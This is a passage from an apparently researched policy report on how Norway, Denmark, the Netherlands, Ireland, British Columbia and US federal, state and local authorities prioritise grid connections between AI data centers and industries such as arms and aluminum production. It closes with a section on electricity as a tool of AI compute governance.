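Denmark charges every project the same deposit, which works out to DKK 50,000 per megawatt for a 10 MW factory and less than DKK 1,700 per megawatt for a 300 MW data center. The Texas deposit rises with project size, so it does more to discourage very large speculative requests.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a reform in April 2025 that gives firm connection dates only to projects that are ready, for example those that have secured land. Power plants and batteries must also fit the government's plan for clean electricity. Under the rules approved then, data centers and factories only had to be ready.

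These tests remove weak projects, but they don't help a grid company choose between two strong ones that need the same transformer. They may also favor a rich data center developer over an arms maker that is waiting for a government order. Norway's energy ministry disagrees, arguing that arms makers can prove maturity with long-term delivery contracts. That may be true, but in 2025 the ammunition company Nammo had still not sent its grid company the documents for its later needs.

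### Norway's security exception

Section 3-8 of Norway's Energy Act, which took effect on July 1, 2026, lets the government order grid companies to give a named customer priority for a new connection or more capacity when this is necessary to protect national security interests. Before deciding, the energy ministry must ask other relevant ministries whether the customer needs priority, according to the text that parliament passed, Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 82* (2026). The order can override the rest of the Energy Act and the terms of grid licenses.

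The Norwegian state already had the power to ration electricity among connected customers when energy runs short, and to requisition supplies in war or a comparable crisis. Neither power would give a factory its first connection in peacetime.

The ministry took the broad term "national security interests" from the Security Act. It includes defense, relations with allies, economic stability and the basic functioning of society. The ministry declined to list which industries do or don't qualify. Norway's data center association had asked it to make data centers eligible if they support vital public functions, and the law does not exclude them. A data center that serves the armed forces could therefore, in principle, move ahead of a factory.

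The necessity test is much narrower. The government needs evidence that a specific number of megawatts serves a specific activity, and that national security would suffer without that activity. The customer normally has to try the ordinary process first. Officials then ask whether it could:

- use another source of energy;
- cut consumption elsewhere in its business;
- postpone part of the load or accept a flexible connection;
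- build where the grid has room.

They can set an alternative aside only if it would bring disproportionate costs or other drawbacks.

This test could exclude the kind of company that parliament wanted to help. An arms maker that could build elsewhere, as Nammo said in 2023 that it might, has a weaker claim than one tied to its site. Nammo and the defense industry's association told the ministry that requiring customers to try the ordinary process first was too strict. NVE, Statnett and the aluminum producer Hydro wanted the government to use this authority only in special cases. The ministry kept the threshold high because losing a reservation can seriously harm the company that held it.

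Priority also covers only the connection, so Section 3-8 would not help a smelter that cannot afford the power.

### What the passed-over customer can lose

A priority order also specifies which customers must give way. They can lose a reservation or a place in the queue, but not capacity they have "taken into use".

Data center companies asked what that phrase meant. According to the answer, quoted in CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), the customer must have a connection agreement, and Elhub, Norway's central database for electricity metering, must have received the customer's meter readings. Spending money on construction does not protect the customer by itself. To judge how much capacity is in use, officials look at the agreement and at whether the customer has installed equipment that can draw that much power.

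If a developer has reserved 150 MW, has connected a first phase of 60 MW and is constructing the building for the rest, the government could still give the remaining 90 MW to an ammunition plant. A developer that builds in phases therefore risks losing reserved capacity until it connects the last phase. The armed forces warned the ministry that exempting existing customers could limit military readiness, but the ministry left that problem to the older requisition laws.

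A customer that is passed over keeps its legal right to a connection but has to wait longer. The grid company must still connect it without undue delay, and the customer normally keeps its maturity date. Even so, the wait may end the project, as happened when Iverson lost the reservation for its ammonia plant under the ordinary readiness rules.

### Why compensation is limited

The ministry considered three parties that might pay a customer for such a delay: the grid company, the state and the customer that benefits.

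The ministry expects most claims against the grid company to fail, because the government makes the decision and the grid company cannot prevent it. Contracts may still matter in a particular dispute. The ministry also argues that the state owes nothing for a valid decision, because parliament may grant such powers within constitutional limits. The customer that benefits might have to pay under the general law of damages, but Section 3-8 does not require it to.

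Norway's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions, set the remaining limit. The ministry doubts that a reservation counts as property, since the holder cannot sell it. But it accepts that a project may be so far along that its owner has a legitimate expectation of power. A court would then ask, among other things, whether the owner had to bear "an individual and excessive burden". The owner's investments and permits would count in its favor, while the national security need would weigh heavily against the owner.

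On September 7, 2026, the ministry proposed a partial remedy in *Forslag til endringer i forskrift om tariffer og rapporteringsplikt for omsetningskonsesjonærer* (Energidepartementet, 2026). Grid companies would refund what a passed-over customer had paid for grid studies and upgrades that it could no longer use. A customer that lost part of its reservation could give up the rest and reclaim those payments too. The prioritized customer would pay its normal share of the upgrades it used, and other grid users would cover any shortfall through their tariffs.

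The proposal would not cover the developer's buildings, canceled equipment orders or lost rent. For an AI campus, those losses are likely to be far larger than the grid payments. The law firm CMS advises data center operators to include the risk in their assessments and to limit their contractual liability to customers.

### Has a defense user moved ahead?

Apparently, no priority decisions have been made under Section 3-8 yet. In its September paper, the ministry explains the section in detail, but it discusses such decisions only as a possibility and expects few of them.

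The section may still influence decisions without any formal order. A grid company that knows the government can intervene has a reason to find a few megawatts for an arms plant early, and a data center developer has a reason to agree to a swap. Such deals would be hard for outsiders to detect.

### Norway's pause on data centers

Section 3-8 moves one customer at a time, but on November 9, 2026, Norway's Statnett stopped reserving grid capacity for the whole data center industry. It intends to resume by August 1, 2027.

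Statnett had already paused new reservations in northern Norway, north of the Svartisen glacier. According to its *Svarbrev* (2026), a June letter to the energy regulator, it did so because of doubts about whether the grid could securely supply more consumption, and customers who already had reservations kept them.

The November pause also affects developers that already have reservations. Statnett has stopped processing new applications for technical approval of data centers' installations and has suspended pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). This probably explains why only 6 of the 24 reservations for the period up to August 1 can go ahead as normal (Sævold, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, 2026). Haakon Bryhni, an IT veteran, called the delay of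 about eight months "an eternity in the AI industry" (Sævold, *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*, 2026).

*Norway's Grid Hits Pause* (Teige, 2026) reports that Statnett said the pause would help keep the grid stable while it wrote new technical requirements. Outside Section 3-8, Norwegian grid companies may treat customers differently only for reasons related to the grid. Statnett can therefore defend a pause based on how data centers behave electrically much more easily than one based on their value to society.

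Energy minister Terje Aasland, announcing the policy the same day, said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data center that wanted to come to Norway, and that power had to go to purposes that serve the public interest. Digitalization minister Torgeir Micaelsen, who announced it with him, still called data centers part of the country's critical infrastructure, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

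### From neutrality to licensing

Aasland and Micaelsen also announced that data centers would need a license that sets conditions for building and running them. The government plans to have the requirements ready by the autumn of 2027. Cryptocurrency miners are unlikely to get a license, because the government does not consider mining beneficial to society.

Labour, the governing party, had long resisted this. A minister told Stortinget in the 2024–25 session that licensing would break radically with a system that gives municipalities an important role in approving data centers. In March 2026 parliament considered a Socialist Left proposal for national licensing, but instead asked the government to review the effects of further development and propose a ban on new crypto-mining centers, according to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026). That month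 the government and Statnett said they remained committed to a "technology-neutral" connection process, according to Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026).

In June, Aasland rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, 2026, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*). As late as August, Karianne Tung, then digitalization minister, opposed licensing because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment.

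Micaelsen replaced Tung in September. That autumn, state energy officials warned that Norway could run short of energy within a few years if the data center boom continued. Labour has no majority in parliament, and Norway's News in English noted that the crackdown might help the party pass its budget. Each of these probably contributed to the crackdown.

If Statnett resumes reserving capacity on August 1, 2027, and the licensing rules arrive in October, developers will have two months to rush for reservations. The government could prevent this by making new reservations conditional on a later license.

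### Denmark ranks by use

In February 2026 Denmark was still relying on readiness to decide grid connections, but by the end of June its politicians had agreed to rank users by what they do with the power.

Denmark acted quickly because developers had requested about 60 GW of new grid connections, while national demand peaks at around 7 GW. Data centers accounted for 14 GW of those requests, about twice the national peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*.

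On February 27, the Danish Energy Agency (Energistyrelsen, 2026) wrote that a well-planned temporary pause in new connections could be part of a grid company's duty to manage its capacity responsibly, if companies used the time to agree on uniform criteria. The agency did not regard such a pause as a refusal to connect. Energinet then paused large new connections for three months from March.

Energinet's own criteria, published in May alongside its three gates, favor projects that relieve the grid, use capacity already reserved, or fit into existing stations without much new equipment. They also protect ordinary growth among small consumers. An engineer can apply all of these criteria without judging whether a project benefits the country.

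The June agreement would add that question. It has broad support in the Danish parliament, according to Enerdata's *Danish government unveils proposal to prioritise power grid access* (2026). Energinet and other grid companies would sort projects into categories set by politicians and consider how "grid-friendly" each project is. They could refuse requests under specific conditions.

Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026) describes a plan that ranks users for grid connection in four categories, with ordinary data centers normally in the lowest. Households, vital public services, the electrification of industry and transport, renewable power, hydrogen projects and energy storage all rank higher. A data center tied to a "critical societal function" can qualify for the top category, but the plan doesn't clearly define that term.

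That exception could undo much of the ranking. Many large data centers have a hospital, a bank or a government agency among their tenants. If one such tenant is enough to qualify, developers will make sure to find one. It is also unclear whether an arms factory would count as critical or only as industry.

The agreement needed legislation to take effect. The broad majority behind it makes a law likely, but in late August Tu.no still described the scheme as a plan. Without a new law, Energinet has to rely on grid-related criteria.

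### Dutch categories and Irish conditions

Since January 1, 2026, rules from the Dutch energy regulator, ACM, have let three groups get priority in areas where the grid is full. The groups are projects that relieve the grid, such as batteries that charge when it has room; public safety, including the armed forces; and basic needs, such as drinking water and schools. A project's place in the queue and its maturity no longer determine the order in these areas.

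Under these rules, a Dutch army base can move ahead of a data center without a minister having to declare the base necessary for national security. But most Dutch industry is outside the three groups, so a steelworks or chip-equipment factory waits in the same queue as data centers. The Danish list is more favorable to industry, at least when a company is replacing fossil fuels with electricity.

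The Netherlands also has a 2023 rule that in practice restricts new hyperscale data centers, the largest type, to two designated areas. Projects elsewhere fail at the planning stage, before the grid company has to choose between applicants.

Ireland requires data centers above a certain size to provide generating capacity equal to what they want from the grid. The energy regulator, the CRU, issued the rules in December 2025, a year in which data centers used 23% of the country's metered electricity. Larger data centers need controllable power plants or storage at or near the site before they can draw their full load. Developers also have six years to add new Irish renewable generation equal to at least 80% of a data center's annual use.

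Under the Irish rules, a 100 MW data center running at full load would need about 701,000 MWh of new renewable electricity a year. Supplying that from onshore wind would take about 285 MW of turbines, if they average 28% of their maximum output. A chip factory asking for the same 100 MW would not have to meet this requirement. The rules therefore favor other industries without formally ranking users, by making data centers more expensive to connect. Developers that can't quickly get turbines or batteries lose the most, although grid companies also consider how crowded the local grid is.

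### British Columbia's quota

British Columbia chose to limit the amount of power available to data centers instead of setting a condition for connection. In October 2025 the Canadian province announced that data centers would compete every two years for 400 MW, with 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers. Mines, gas plants and other established industries would not have to compete. The 400 MW total is less than the 480 MW connection that TeraWulf bought at Hawesville.

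Under a quota, unlike a pause, other users know how much power they could lose to data centers. Officials can also compare bids, so a developer has to offer the province something for its megawatts. But the right number is hard to choose. If it is too low, capacity may sit idle while projects go elsewhere. A quota for a whole province also doesn't show whether a particular substation has room.

### The case against ranking

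European law requires grid companies to treat customers objectively and without discrimination. Norway is outside the EU but follows these rules through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. Norway's energy ministry argues that Section 3-8 complies because national security is an objective reason for treating customers differently. If a court disagreed, the government could try to use the agreement's exception for essential security interests, but that exception has a high threshold.

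That justification is convincing for an ammunition plant, but it would be harder to use for a list that puts hydrogen above computing. Governments that rank users by economic value will need another objective reason, such as emissions cuts or a user's effect on the grid.

First come, first served favors companies with the money and staff to apply early in several places, which data center developers do more easily than most factories.

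Investors object that ranking makes a reservation less reliable, and banks will not lend billions against a connection that a minister can give to someone else. After the November announcement, Reynir Jóhannesson of the Norwegian data center association warned that data centers would go to other countries if the measures hurt the industry (Digi.no, *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner*, 2026). Some would leave, though several of Norway's neighbors already had stricter rules in August. A government that wants to keep power for other users may also accept losing some of these projects.

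Investors have a stronger complaint about sudden changes than about ranking itself. A developer that reserved capacity after July 1, 2026, knew about Section 3-8 and could plan for it. But the same developer had heard ministers reject ranking in June and licensing in August, and then faced a pause and a licensing plan in November. Protecting capacity in use and giving notice of new rules would address much of the concern, while refunds would help only a little.

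Officials may also rank users badly. They know less than companies do about which projects will succeed, and every industry will lobby for a better category. Denmark ranks hydrogen above ordinary data centers, but in Norway, Iverson's hydrogen-based ammonia project held its reservation for years without being built.

Governments that call their rules neutral make such choices too. Norwegian grid companies, for example, have to keep room for "ordinary consumption". On the main transmission grid, this means customers below 5 MW that expect to use less than 20 GWh a year, or about 2.3 MW on average. A factory that draws 4.9 MW during a single daily shift can qualify, but a data center that draws 4.9 MW day and night can't, because it would use 43 GWh a year.

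Officials also have an easier judgment to make under Section 3-8 than under the Danish list. They use evidence from the affected parties to judge whether the country needs one plant's megawatts by a certain date, rather than whether hydrogen is worth more than computing. But each case takes time and political attention, so the method would not work for a queue of hundreds of projects. Countries that rank by category can limit the damage from a bad choice by requiring favored projects to pass the same readiness tests as everyone else, and by taking back the capacity if they stall.

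## Who decides in the United States?

Federal regulators, states and local governments each control part of how a project gets power, and a developer may need approval from all three. Norway's government can order a grid company to connect an ammunition plant before a data center, but American law has no close equivalent for an ordinary connection queue.

### Three levels of government

The Federal Power Act of 1935 split authority over electricity. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales, local distribution lines and power plants, and decide where most new lines and plants may go. Cities and counties control land use.

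If a developer wants 300 MW for a data center in Ohio, the county or township decides whether the land can be used for one. The state utility commission approves the local utility's rates and contract terms for the power, and a state siting board licenses any major new transmission line. The utility and PJM follow rules that FERC approves when they study how the data center would affect the main grid, but FERC does not vote on the data center itself.

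| Level | How it can speed a project | How it can slow or stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Require faster studies or allow earlier non-firm service | Reject a grid operator's connection rules |
| State | Approve special contracts, lines and air permits quickly | Refuse a permit, set costly terms or impose a moratorium |
| City or county | Zone land so that data centers need no separate vote | Refuse a rezoning or ban new sites |

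In most of Texas, FERC does not regulate the wholesale power market because ERCOT's grid has few links to its neighbors. The state's utility commission oversees both wholesale and retail power there.

### Does any of them rank users?

None of these authorities appears to rank applicants for a grid connection by strategic value. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination in the rates and terms that FERC regulates, and state law generally requires a utility to serve any customer in its territory that accepts its terms. An arms plant and a data center therefore apply under much the same rules.

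Some rules treat users differently, usually because of cost or safety. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered the utility AEP Ohio to make new data centers above 25 MW pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The commission was worried about who would pay for idle equipment, and did not consider whether computing matters more than steelmaking. For safety, utilities try to spare hospitals and waterworks in a blackout.

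President Trump's July 2025 executive order on data centers comes closer to a ranking. It promises faster federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of load, and for the lines and plants that serve them. But few projects depend mainly on federal permits, and the order does not move anyone up a utility's queue.

Federal regulators at FERC have also declined to rule that the grid operator PJM can refuse large loads it cannot serve reliably. PJM's market monitor requested the ruling in a complaint, which FERC denied in March 2026, according to the trade publication RTO Insider.

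### The federal push for speed

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to start work on a national rule for connecting loads above 20 MW. He acted under an authority that *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes as seldom used. This authority lets the energy secretary propose a rule and set a deadline, but FERC, an independent commission, decides what to adopt. Wright called connecting large loads, including AI data centers, an "urgent issue" and wanted final action by April 30, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025).

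He also said the rule would help factories. Customers could apply to connect a load and a power plant at the same time, which he expected to shorten approvals. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Requests Acceleration of Large Load Interconnection* (2025), former FERC chairman Mark Christie asked who would bear the costs and whether the plan would take over matters that states normally regulate.

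FERC acted first on a narrower problem, data centers built beside power plants in PJM's region. Such a data center takes most of its power straight from the plant, and PJM's rules did not make clear what grid service it needed or what it should pay. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write those terms and offer new kinds of service, which FERC (2026) summarized in a later order:

- interim non-firm service, until the upgrades for full service are finished;
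- a fixed firm reservation, which covers only what the data center expects to draw from the grid;
- a non-firm reservation, which PJM can cut before it cuts firm customers.

Under the fixed reservation, PJM plans and buys capacity only for the reserved amount, and the data center pays a penalty if it draws more, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A 300 MW campus that reserved 50 MW would therefore take up a sixth of the grid capacity needed for full service, but it would have to shut down most of its servers whenever the power plant next door stopped.

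FERC did not issue the national rule by Wright's deadline. In April it promised action by the end of June, and on June 18, 2026 it instead issued six separate orders to the operators of regional grids in the mid-Atlantic (PJM), the Midwest, the central states, California, New England and New York. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that six cases would bring lasting reform faster than a single rulemaking, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* (2026). FERC kept the national docket open.

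Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC's orders fell short of what the administration wanted but left the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, which he called "not a threat" but "a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The orders do not bind ERCOT or the utilities in much of the Southeast and West that belong to no regional operator (Linklaters, 2026).

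### The five issues

FERC can replace a grid operator's rules only after finding them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. In June it made preliminary findings of that kind and gave each operator 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would fix them. The table draws on FERC's summary and its order to PJM.

| Issue | What FERC wants the rules to cover |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | Studies within 60 to 90 days, application fees, stricter proof of readiness at each stage, disclosure of duplicate requests |
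| Costs | Clear figures for grid upgrades and a standard agreement for recovering them from the customer's side |
| Loads beside power plants | Terms for data centers that share a connection with a generator |
| Flexible loads | Grid service for users willing to draw less when the grid is short |
| Power plants near large loads | Terms for a new plant that serves a load close by, for example no more than two substations away |

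The operators would also have to consider cheaper ways to get more out of existing lines, such as better conductors or limits that change with the weather. FERC noted in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that these often add capacity within one to three years. NVE approved a similar measure for Nammo's industrial park when it let a power line run hotter.

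The proposed rules cover factories as well as data centers. FERC suggested defining a large load as any new commercial or industrial customer that draws at least 50 MW at a single site, connects above 69 kilovolts and does not share a connection with a power plant. A new smelter or a 100 MW chip factory would qualify for the faster study but would have to meet the readiness tests and agree to cover upgrade costs.

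Most ammunition plants would fall below the threshold, as would all the power Nammo has received or might need by 2030, which totals less than 30 MW. A small plant would stay in its utility's ordinary process, but larger applicants could already have reserved the capacity it needed. FERC also told the operators not to disrupt existing agreements and to allow time to finish those close to signing. This protects a factory with a contract, but it mostly preserves the lead of data center developers who applied early.

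FERC argues that it alone may regulate how operators study large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades the grid needs, the cost of those upgrades enters transmission rates, and Congress gave FERC authority over those rates. It leaves states to set the terms of retail sales, choose who may make them, and decide where the data center or factory may be built. The law firm White & Case believes FERC is treating its authority over upgrade costs as broad enough to support every reform it proposed.

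### What the operators answered

By July 20 the operators had to report how they would secure enough generation for new large loads (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Their answers on the five issues were due on August 17, but FERC had offered a pause of up to 90 days to any operator preparing its own reforms.

PJM and New York's operator both asked for one. New York's operator argued that it had long had its own rules for connecting large loads and had been working on improvements since February, according to an August FERC (2026) order. PJM outlined new services for flexible loads and better studies of power plants near large users, according to FERC's (2026) August 14 order on PJM's request.

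The substantive replies came in mid-November, when five of the six operators filed changes to their rules, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* reports (Patel, 2026). According to Howland, PJM proposed its joint one-year review of loads and power plants, while others focused on flexible power use, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and making costs clearer. PJM's review would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for studying a load, but it would settle the supply of power at the same time.

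Other parties can respond to the November filings until December 15, according to the energy research group RMI, so FERC is unlikely to rule before 2027.

### Two setbacks for PJM

FERC has already ruled on two related PJM plans, and both rulings turned partly on who should pay or who has authority.

PJM had planned to take offers for its backstop purchase from September 30 to October 21. It delayed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan and objected to how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Energy Department then argued, in a rare filing in the case, that PJM should track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that it can charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

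The October 9 ruling matters more for who comes first. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) explains that PJM wanted to let new large loads connect without new generation if they agreed to lose power before other customers when supplies ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

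This may seem inconsistent with FERC's request in June for new services for flexible loads. The difference is probably that those services are for customers who choose to limit their use of the transmission lines. PJM's plan depended on whether a customer had brought enough generation, and the Federal Power Act leaves regulation of generation to the states.

PJM had expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. After the October ruling, the decision about which customers lose power first in a shortage is "largely in the hands of states", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

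Manufacturers also had reason to be wary of PJM's plan. It covered large loads in general, so a new smelter without its own power plant would presumably have been among the first to lose power, which harms a smelter far more than it harms a data center.

### Emergency orders

Federal law lets the government favor defense in some circumstances. During a war or an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand, the energy secretary can use Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity, or a temporary connection. FERC's predecessor used the section during the Second World War to make utilities connect their systems.

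As written, the section would allow an order to connect an arms plant, but recent energy secretaries have used it mainly to keep the whole system supplied. In May 2025 Wright ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania to stay open just before their owners were due to close them, and he has renewed those orders repeatedly. Keeping an old plant open helps every user in the region, including data centers, and customers across the region pay for it.

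During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used the section to authorize ERCOT, PJM and the utility Duke Energy to have data centers and other large sites run their backup generators. This is the clearest case so far of the federal government expecting data centers to free up grid power for other users. The authorization lasted only as long as the storm emergency, and it allowed the same instruction to be given to any large site with a generator.

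### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put contracts for national defense ahead of other contracts. The Defense Department routinely gives its orders a priority rating, and a supplier that receives a rated order has to fill it before unrated ones. Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act in January 2001, together with a natural gas law, to make gas companies keep selling to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy.

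A rated order under the Defense Production Act could move an arms plant's transformer to the front of a factory's order book, which may save a year or more now that the average wait is two to three years. It would not create room on a full power line. The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities, and its definition of materials includes energy, so a president could try to allocate electricity. No administration in recent decades appears to have used this authority to move one user ahead of another on a power grid.

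Title III lets the government expand supply through purchases, grants or loans once the president determines that a product is essential to national defense and that industry will not provide enough of it in time without help. President Biden made that determination for transformers and other grid parts in June 2022, but the Energy Department's first awards went to heat pump makers.

President Trump made a series of such determinations in April 2026, with separate ones for grid equipment, coal, natural gas, petroleum and large-scale energy infrastructure. A determination permits spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money. Even if a subsidized factory makes more transformers, anyone can buy them, so AI companies can still outbid a foundry unless the government also sets priorities among buyers.

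### Defense-critical infrastructure

In 2015, Congress created one category that does depend on a user's value to defense. The energy secretary can designate sites as "critical defense facilities" if they are vital to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. The lines and substations that serve them then count as defense-critical electric infrastructure.

The designation mainly concerns protection against attack. If the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack or a severe solar storm, the secretary can order utilities to protect that infrastructure. No president has declared such an emergency, and a substation with no spare capacity would not qualify.

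The federal government has also used the critical defense facility category for other purposes. In December 2020 the Energy Department barred utilities that serve these facilities from buying certain Chinese equipment for them. The Biden administration suspended the order the next month and later revoked it. In May 2025 President Trump told the department to start designating AI data centers located at its sites, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate.

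An AI data center could therefore enter the only federal category based on defense value before a privately owned ammunition plant does. The order covers only data centers linked to the department, some of which would support nuclear weapons work. Still, a list like this favors whichever users the government thinks to include.

### States and counties say no

While FERC was pressing New York's grid operator to connect large loads faster, the state adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers. The two policies can legally coexist because FERC left siting to the states. The moratorium does not cover chip factories, so projects like the complex Micron is building near Syracuse can keep moving through the queue. The unnamed company that agreed to buy part of Alcoa's closed smelter site at Massena may have to wait.

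Texas, which had spent years attracting data centers, halted permits for them in late summer 2026 while ERCOT audited its queue to learn which projects were real. The state resumed permitting in November, before ERCOT had filed its findings. This suggests that it wanted a check on the queue more than a lasting limit.

Local governments can use zoning, a blunter tool. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centers and collects a large share of its tax revenue from them. In March 2025 its board of supervisors voted to end the automatic right to build data centers in parts of the county where zoning had allowed them. Developers there now need a public hearing and the board's approval.

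On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

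Those reasons have little to do with weapons or aluminum production, so local votes help other industries mostly by accident. A county that refuses a data center does not control who gets the power instead. The developer may give up its reservation, and the next applicant in line may be another data center just across the county border. Residents who object to noise and turbines may also object to a smelter.

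### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI responded to complaints about electricity bills by signing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies cannot carry it out alone because state commissions set retail rates and FERC oversees how regional markets divide their costs.

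Data centers can also raise other customers' bills even when they pay in full for their own capacity. In the made-up capacity auction described earlier, 5,000 MW of new data centers doubled the price from $100 to $200 per MW-day. The data centers would pay the full $1 million a day for their own capacity, but the other customers' bill would rise from $10 million to $20 million a day.

The promise to supply new generation therefore matters more than the promise to pay. If the data centers in the example opened with 5,000 MW of new plants, the auction price would stay near $100. If they bought the output of existing plants, other customers would have to replace it, and the purchase would do little to hold down the price. With turbines scarce until the end of the decade, buying existing output is often quicker, and the wording lets a company keep its promise that way without helping other customers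 much.

### Who should come first?

Supporters of giving AI priority argue that if a country's leading companies wait five years for a substation, its rivals gain time that no later reform can recover. FERC said in its June news release that quick connections were critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" (FERC). Supporters add that AI companies can afford to pay for grid upgrades that the country needed anyway. The argument for priority is strongest for data centers that train leading models or serve the armed forces, and much weaker for ordinary storage and video, which use the same substations.

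The administration denies that there is a trade-off. The same news release lists bringing factories back to the United States as a goal, and the same rules would speed both data centers and factories. That approach works where one more transformer or a better study is enough, but the rules do not determine who should get the last 40 MW at a substation where nobody can add capacity until 2031.

Advocates for industry argue that smelters and arms plants cannot match AI companies' bids for power, and that a plant, once closed, rarely reopens. Industry's needs can also be small. Producing the materials for CSIS's extreme war scenario would take about half the power of a one-gigawatt data center campus. Few advocates ask for industry to have outright priority. SAFE wants factories to have the same priority as AI, and CSIS wants a faster route for critical suppliers. A modest exception for a 10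 MW ammunition plant would barely affect data centers. Supplying cheap power to the planned 1.2 GW smelter in Oklahoma would have a much larger effect, and other customers would probably have to pay part of the cost.

Consumer advocates point out that households can neither negotiate a contract nor move to another grid. Households did not ask for the new lines, and many see no reason to pay for them. In July 2026, advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC had proposed safeguards to protect transmission customers, mostly utilities, from one another, but it left the states to do the same for retail customers, so a household's protection depends on its own state commission.

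In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states jointly called on PJM to buy new capacity and charge the suppliers of new data centers for it, unless those data centers had secured their own capacity or agreed to have their power cut. Under this plan, AI companies could still connect quickly and households would not pay for the new capacity, but factories would get no special treatment.

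That compromise depended on being able to cut power to some customers first, and FERC's October ruling leaves most of that authority with the states. Each of the 13 states would have to write its own rule. A state that imposed strict cuts could lose projects to a neighbor that did not, while still sharing the same shortage.

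## Could control of electricity be used to govern AI?

Grid operators and governments ration connections mainly to protect the grid, other customers or national defense. Some AI policy researchers are interested in using the same meters and contracts to govern AI. Companies need large amounts of electricity to train the most capable AI systems, so whoever measures or supplies it can learn something about who is training them. A government might also slow training by withholding power, or supply power only on certain terms.

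Using electricity to govern AI would be a form of compute governance, which means steering AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the processing power ("compute") behind it. Governments already do this in other ways. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

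### Why chips are the usual handle

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- It is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialized chips in a big building with heavy cooling.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm.
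- It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs over 90% of data center graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four, and rated no other input "high" on any of them. Electricity has some of the same advantages.

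| Property | AI chips | Electricity for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters are hard to hide | Grid companies meter their customers, but a private power plant can bypass the meter |
| Excludable | Sellers and cloud companies can refuse a customer | Grid companies can refuse a site, unless it generates its own power |
| Quantifiable | Chip count times speed | Very precise in megawatt-hours, much less so in compute |
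| Concentrated supply | A few firms worldwide | Thousands of power plants in many countries |

Power is weakest on the last property, concentrated supply. The United States alone has roughly 12,000 to 15,000 power plants of 1 MW or more (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A country that loses access to TSMC's chips cannot replace them for years, but a country short of electricity can burn gas or coal, dam a river or build solar parks. Large gas turbines come closest to a global chokepoint because so few companies make them, but restricting their sale would also deprive every other electricity user of new power plants.

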